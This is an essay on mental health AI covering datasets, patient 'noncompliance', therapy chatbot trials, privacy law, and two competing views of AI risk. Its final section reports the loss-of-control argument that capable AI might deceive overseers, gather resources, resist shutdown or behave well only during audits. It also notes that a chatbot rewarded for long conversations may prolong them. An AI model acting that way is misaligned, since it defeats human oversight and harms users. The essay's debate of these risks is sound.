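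Gong and colleagues report that Reddit and Twitter remain the dominant sources, that most datasets still rely on self-disclosure, forum membership or other weak evidence of illness, and that experts often join the work late. They also warn that errors in self-disclosed labels are not random, because disclosure varies with stigma, access to care and each platform's customs. The Twitter equation above has this problem.

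The main alternative is to collect data in clinics with patients' consent. Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems*, found 89 datasets of real clinical data. These usually have better evidence for a diagnosis, but many are small, and several cover fewer than 30 people. The review also found inconsistent annotation standards and little variety in language and culture. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (2026) lists clinical collections going back to 2007.

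The 2022 study would be harder to repeat with clinical data. Mandal and colleagues classify 50 of the 89 datasets as private, 17 as restricted and only 22 as public. Access is limited for good reason, since the records are intimate. But Mathur and colleagues could find the veteran's impossible age only because the creators let outsiders read the file. As developers move to better-protected data, independent scrutiny will depend more on the kind of audit rights that AI Now had been asking for.

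None of these changes deals with the shortage of care that Reddit users described. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* comes closest. Its conclusion still presents prediction as promising, but it describes the task as a sociotechnical problem and calls for people with mental illness to help define what would work for them.

### "Noncompliance" and care frictions

Kaziunas also co-wrote *Care Frictions* (2022) with Eleanor Burgess, the first author, and Maia Jacobs. The paper is about the expectations of patients built into health technology. It uses three case studies to reconsider patients whom clinicians call noncompliant because they don't follow a treatment plan.

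Burgess and colleagues start from "patient work", the effort of learning about a chronic illness and managing it over time. Much health technology supports an official version of this work, in which patients track symptoms, take medicines and report to their clinicians. They observe that people may not follow these instructions and may actively resist them. They treat this as friction between prescribed care and a patient's life rather than a defect in the patient. On this view, managing an illness includes deciding that a task is impossible this week or not worth the burden.

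Other researchers have recorded many such conflicts. In *Charting the COVID Long Haul Experience* (2024), people with long Covid said doctors had told them to work less or not at all, but they kept working because they had bills to pay. *When Ubiquitous Health Data Stops Helping* (2026), an interview study of people near the end of life, found that advice aimed at long-term health conflicted with what mattered to them in the time they had left. A program that tracked whether patients followed advice would record a failure in both cases, though the patients had understood the advice and had sensible reasons for not following it.

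Suppose an app scores patients by dividing the doses they take by the doses their doctor prescribed. Two people each take 21 of 30 tablets and score 70 per cent. One forgets the other nine, while the other skips them on days when he has to drive for work because they cause nausea. A reminder may help the person who forgets, but it won't help the driver, who needs a different medicine or schedule. If a clinic then uses the score as a proxy for motivation, it may give up on a patient who has been thinking carefully about the treatment. A prediction model trained on the clinic's records would apply the same judgement to other patients.

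Extra prompts can also make matters worse by adding to patients' work. Rajabiyazdi, Babione and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Working Towards Patient Engagement in Developing Technology Prototypes*, studied a self-management platform for people with several chronic illnesses in a two-month pilot. They draw on a model in which the balance between patients' workload and capacity affects whether they can start using a digital tool and keep using it. Patients who stop using an app may be the ones with the most illness to manage, so a developer who assumes they aren't interested could overlook those in greatest need.

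A legitimate refusal can still be unsafe. A person with type 1 diabetes who stops taking insulin is in danger whatever the reason, and a clinician needs to know. *Medication nonadherence*, a review of two decades of research, argues for using technology more to measure how people take their medicines. But it also describes nonadherence as something that changes over time and involves many people besides the patient. The two positions are compatible if software records both missed doses and the reasons for them. An app could let the driver report nausea, pause the reminders and ask for a new prescription, but a clinician would still need time to read and answer the message.

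## Therapy chatbots and the debate over AI risk, 2022 to 2026

A therapy chatbot seems to need no clinician's time, because software answers the patient. Kaziunas discussed such programs with Hannah Zeavin, a historian of teletherapy and then an assistant professor at Indiana, in the Indiana University podcast episode *The Doctor is in…the AI?* The undated episode probably dates from autumn 2022, because the host says that both guests were new to Bloomington "this fall" and that Zeavin's book *The Distance Cure* came out the previous year.

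At the time, many therapy chatbots selected replies that developers had written in advance. Most trials since then have studied generative chatbots, which compose each reply afresh, so they test the two speakers' claims on newer technology than the speakers mainly had in mind.

### What Kaziunas and Zeavin said

Kaziunas thought people had taken to chatbots, "as shallow as they are in terms of providing care", largely because they lacked an understanding doctor or therapist nearby. Their use of a chatbot therefore did not show that it was good for them or for the health system. Kaziunas wanted designers to ask what kind of care the software made possible.

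Zeavin agreed that care was scarce but doubted that scarcity fully explained why people used chatbots, since people don't take whatever is on offer. Companies also build these apps like games, with streaks and cute characters such as a penguin, so that users keep coming back. Zeavin said that the published evidence of benefit was very poor and that most apps had none. If scarcity is the main reason people use chatbots, they should use them less once they can see a therapist, but they might keep using an app that works like a game.

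In the conversation, Zeavin argued from history that teletherapy has long been promoted as a way to reach everyone but has mostly failed to do so. Zeavin cited a *Time* report that access grew by only 4 or 5 per cent when therapy moved online during the pandemic, because therapists had no free hours to fill. Zeavin also thought that popular mental health chatbots felt much like a smoother version of ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist.

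Kaziunas worried most about giving every community the same product. During the Michigan fieldwork, patients who had waited months for an appointment were glad to see a doctor in Texas or South Carolina by video. But the people who said care had changed their lives usually had local doctors and support from others who knew about the closed factories, the lack of transport and the trouble getting food. Kaziunas said on the podcast that a uniform approach could keep people from the care they need, but didn't explain how. One possibility is that a health plan buys an app, counts the town as served and stops trying to recruit a therapist.

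Kaziunas proposed participatory design that starts early, so that patients, nurses, community health workers and local doctors help decide what the problem is, not only comment on a finished product. In some places Kaziunas would include churches and other faith groups. Kaziunas was encouraged by Nightscout and OpenAPS, but noted that diabetes raises different issues. Zeavin's example was Being, an app that the artist Rashaad Newsome made to help Black people deal with depression and anger.

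Kaziunas also questioned universities' partnerships with technology companies. Researchers want the companies' computing power, and the companies want patient data from hospitals and clinics. Kaziunas said that academics should examine the ethics of these partnerships, but did not call for an end to them.

The later public record adds little to these views. In April 2025, Kaziunas gave a talk on the social impacts and ethical challenges of AI in health care at a summit in Bloomington. The talk is on the agenda in Indiana CTSI's *Explore AI & Health Research at IU Bloomington*, but the organisers' summary of the day does not include what Kaziunas said. researchr's *chi 2025* lists a paper Kaziunas wrote with Chun-Han Ariel Wang and Chia-Fang Chung on how people with food allergies use social media, and rankdblp's publication list has another co-authored paper for the same conference in 2026.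 The Ada Lovelace Institute has a biography of Kaziunas, but no article or talk for the institute was found.

### Data that HIPAA does not reach

Kaziunas, who claimed no expertise in policy, said on the podcast that HIPAA defines health data narrowly. Developers now try to infer people's mental health from how they use their phones, what they post, their facial expressions and how they walk. Schools and workplace wellness programs also collect such data. Kaziunas added that other scholars dispute whether these inferences are accurate.

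Vale (2026) supports the legal point in *Building the Moral Infrastructure of Mental Health AI*, writing that HIPAA covers only a fraction of the tools now in use and that consumer mental health apps largely fall outside it. The law depends on who holds the information, not on how sensitive it is. HIPAA protects what a person tells a psychiatrist about suicidal thoughts, but usually not the same words typed into a consumer app. As an example of what this can lead to, Zeavin described a text-message service for teenagers in distress that sold data to improve companies' customer support.

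Extending HIPAA to these apps would close one gap but would not ensure compliance. The AI Now Institute says that AI tools handling private conversations and clinical notes already often fail to comply with the law. Extending it also would not settle whether clinicians should trust patients or sensors about an illness. Vale, a sociologist who has studied developers of mental health AI for six years, often met researchers who trusted sensors over patients. One psychologist told Vale that "people are very unreliable". If a woman says she is getting worse but her phone records that she is sleeping and moving about normally, a law restricting who sees the data would not make a clinician believe her.

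### Whether the chatbots help

In the strongest trial, reported in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with an AI chatbot, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them is probably due to what they received.

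Anxiety scores, on a scale from 0 to 21, fell by 2.15 points more in the chatbot group than in the waiting-list group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.65 to 2.65). This is a real but modest gain, because the bands for mild, moderate and severe anxiety are about 5 points wide. Depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, fell by 1.99 points more than in the waiting-list group. Well-being also improved, but PTSD symptoms did not differ among the groups.

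The chatbot group's anxiety also fell by 2.17 points more than that of the group therapy patients. This sounds like a victory over human care until one compares the two control groups. If A, G and W are the average changes in anxiety with the AI, group therapy and the waiting list, then

G − W = (A − W) − (A − G) = −2.15 − (−2.17) = 0.02.

Group therapy therefore did no more for anxiety than waiting did. The chatbot beat a human treatment that wasn't working for anxiety, so the result is little evidence of how it would compare with a good therapist.

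This trial weakens Zeavin's claim that evidence of benefit is very poor, at least for the best recent chatbots. Kaziunas's claim is harder to overturn, because heavy use does not prove benefit. But the trial measured benefit separately from use, and its results are some evidence against calling the care "shallow". Students who felt a stronger bond with the chatbot used it more and improved more. However, the researchers did not assign the bond at random, and some students may have felt closer to the chatbot because they were already recovering.

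Other trials differ mainly in what they compare the chatbot with, and that choice can decide the result. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that people with depression who used Therabot, a generative chatbot built at the university, had an average fall in symptoms of 51 per cent. But many people seek help when they feel at their worst and would have improved somewhat anyway:

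fall among users = effect of the chatbot + fall that would have happened without it.

The 51 per cent is the left-hand side. Only the comparison with people who did not get Therabot can isolate the chatbot's effect.

Comparing a chatbot with no treatment can't show whether the therapy built into it matters. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compared an app based on a recognised brief therapy with ordinary ChatGPT. After three weeks, both groups of users had fewer depressive symptoms than people who got nothing. Any attentive conversation may help, or people may report feeling better because they know they have received something.

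Some researchers have chosen more demanding comparisons. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week trial in 2023 in which 160 people received either the scripted version of the chatbot Woebot or one with generative features, without being told which. This design can isolate the effect of the generative features, though two weeks is very short. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes a six-week trial in which 540 adults used either a generative app or a digital workbook. The researchers measured engagement and symptoms as separate main outcomes, matching Kaziunas's distinction between use and benefit.

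*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* puts the drop-out rate from digital treatments without human guidance as high as 96 per cent. Developers therefore have good reason to want apps that people keep using, since patients can't benefit from an app they have abandoned. But if developers reward a chatbot for long conversations, it may learn to prolong them with people who would do better to call a friend.

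In *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noted that most earlier reviews covered chatbots that follow scripts or retrieve stored replies, rather than generative ones. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) pointed out that reviewers had often pooled trials with different age groups and comparisons.

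None of this tests Kaziunas's claim about communities. Shoshani and colleagues studied students with an average age of 23, who had little in common with unemployed residents of a Michigan factory town. To find out whether chatbots block other care, researchers could introduce one in some randomly chosen towns but not others, then count how many people in each town saw a therapist over the next few years. The existing trials also can't show why people turn to chatbots, because the researchers decided who got one.

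### Evidence of harm

The Therabot trial also gives some of the clearest evidence on safety, because staff monitored it. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Staff stepped in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety and another 13 times to correct Therabot's responses. Dartmouth's announcement mentions only 106 people, evidently those who used the chatbot. That is about one intervention for every four users, though some users may have needed several.

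The 28 cases should not be counted as injuries. In the 15 safety cases, the danger may have come from the illness rather than the software, and staff were there to respond. But while the trial shows that Therabot was helpful with supervision, it does not show that it would be safe without it. At the same rate, an app with a million similar users would need about 140,000 safety interventions. The real number would probably be lower because many consumer users are less ill. Supervisors would still have to be employed, and the chatbot was built because such people were in short supply. This supports Kaziunas's view that software can't simply replace missing local care.

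Trials of this size are also bad at detecting rare harm. Suppose a chatbot causes a serious crisis in one user in 10,000. The chance that a trial with 336 users, the number in Shoshani and colleagues' chatbot group, will see no such case is

(1 − 1/10,000)³³⁶ ≈ 0.97.

General-purpose chatbots operate on a much larger scale. Vale cites Anthropic's report that 2.9 per cent of interactions with its chatbot Claude are personal exchanges driven by emotional or psychological needs, and says that OpenAI reports a similar share for ChatGPT. Vale puts the total at hundreds of millions of conversations a week. If one in 100,000 of 200 million weekly conversations went badly wrong, that would be 2,000 a week. The true rate is unknown, and these conversations may also prevent crises, so the calculation supports monitoring chatbots after release but does not estimate harm.

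For now the companies mostly decide for themselves how a chatbot should respond to someone who mentions self-harm, including whether to suggest a crisis line and when to end the conversation. They sometimes consult clinicians but rarely the public. Vale expects their choices to become a common standard that will be hard to change by the time regulators step in. Kaziunas's call to involve patients and nurses in defining the problem is therefore more urgent than it was in 2022, although no trial discussed here shows that a chatbot designed that way works better.

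### The accountability view of AI risk

People disagree about whether such failures are the main danger from AI or a minor one compared with what more capable systems might do. Kaziunas did not discuss AI alignment or human extinction on the podcast and has made no known public statement on either, so it would be a mistake to place Kaziunas on either side. Kaziunas no longer works at AI Now, whose current positions are its own.

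AI Now's current work on health care sets out the accountability view, that harm comes from institutions deploying AI now, under financial pressure and with little independent scrutiny. A hospital short of funds buys a tool meant to save money, then uses it to justify cutting staff or overruling nurses. AI Now also warns that chatbots can miss a patient's drug allergies and that "ambient scribes", which write up notes from recorded appointments, can invent conditions. It adds that such tools may even raise a hospital's costs once installation and subscriptions are included.

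The institute is studying these tools with health care unions and other groups, a method it calls new for AI Now. The project's first publication, *Uber for Nursing Part II*, covers platforms on which nurses bid against each other for shifts. AI Now reports that efforts to deregulate these platforms have emerged in nearly half of US states since 2022. It wants public oversight and more power for workers and patients, and suggests that the future of health care may depend on rejecting AI companies' vision of it. That position goes further than that of Kaziunas, Mathur and Lustig, who made a case for not building particular systems.

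Much of this is a research agenda rather than findings. AI Now often says that a tool "may" cause a harm, and some of its best numbers are not about AI. For example, it cites research finding that hospital-acquired complications rose by 25 per cent after private equity firms bought hospitals. That is a good reason to worry about how such owners will use AI, but it doesn't measure the effects of AI itself.

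### The loss-of-control view

Other researchers put the risk of losing control of AI first. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argue that companies are building systems that can plan and act on their own, but nobody knows how to make these systems reliably pursue the intended goals. A capable system with the wrong goal might deceive its overseers, acquire money or computing power, and resist being shut down, because doing so would help it achieve that goal. The resulting loss of control could be permanent. Bengio and colleagues also name social injustice among the risks of AI, so they don't deny the harms that concern AI Now.

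If a chatbot kept lonely users talking late into the night, an alignment researcher would ask why training had produced a system that optimized for conversation instead of users' well-being. AI Now would be more likely to ask who profited from the extra hours and who had the power to stop it.

The accountability side can object that a system may do what its developers intend and still hurt people. The program that passed over sick Black patients accurately predicted cost, as its developers had asked. Better control would not have made it fairer. Such control might even make matters worse by giving a hospital that wants to cut nursing a more reliable way to do it.

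Loss-of-control researchers can reply that audits, appeals and lawsuits mostly work after something has gone wrong, and only while somebody can still withdraw the system. The maker of the cost program could retrain it because the program couldn't resist. A more capable system might behave well only during audits, and a court can't undo a permanent loss of control. This is a serious gap in the accountability view. Loss-of-control research also has a serious gap, because it leaves open whose goals a system should serve.

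The two sides' practical proposals overlap more than their accounts of the problem. Bengio and colleagues want outside auditors to have access to AI systems, developers to report incidents, and the law to protect whistle-blowers and hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. AI Now has long argued for outside audits and clear responsibility. Supporters of both views could back a rule requiring companies to have therapy chatbots independently tested before selling them and to report serious incidents afterwards.

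They would still have to agree on what to test. Someone worried about loss of control would check in a laboratory whether a model deceives its testers or evades limits on what it can do. AI Now wants to know what happens in a particular hospital, including whether managers cut staff after the software arrives, so a model could pass either test and fail the other.

It also matters who does the testing. According to AI Now, the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit, tried to fill gaps in US oversight by having technology companies and hospital systems develop evaluation methods together. AI Now says the coalition failed to produce independent benchmarks and after three years turned to other priorities, including protecting intellectual property. AI Now is not a neutral judge of an industry-backed group, but the case somewhat supports Kaziunas's concern about alliances with technology companies.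 University researchers are obvious candidates to test medical AI, but many of them depend on the same companies for computing power.
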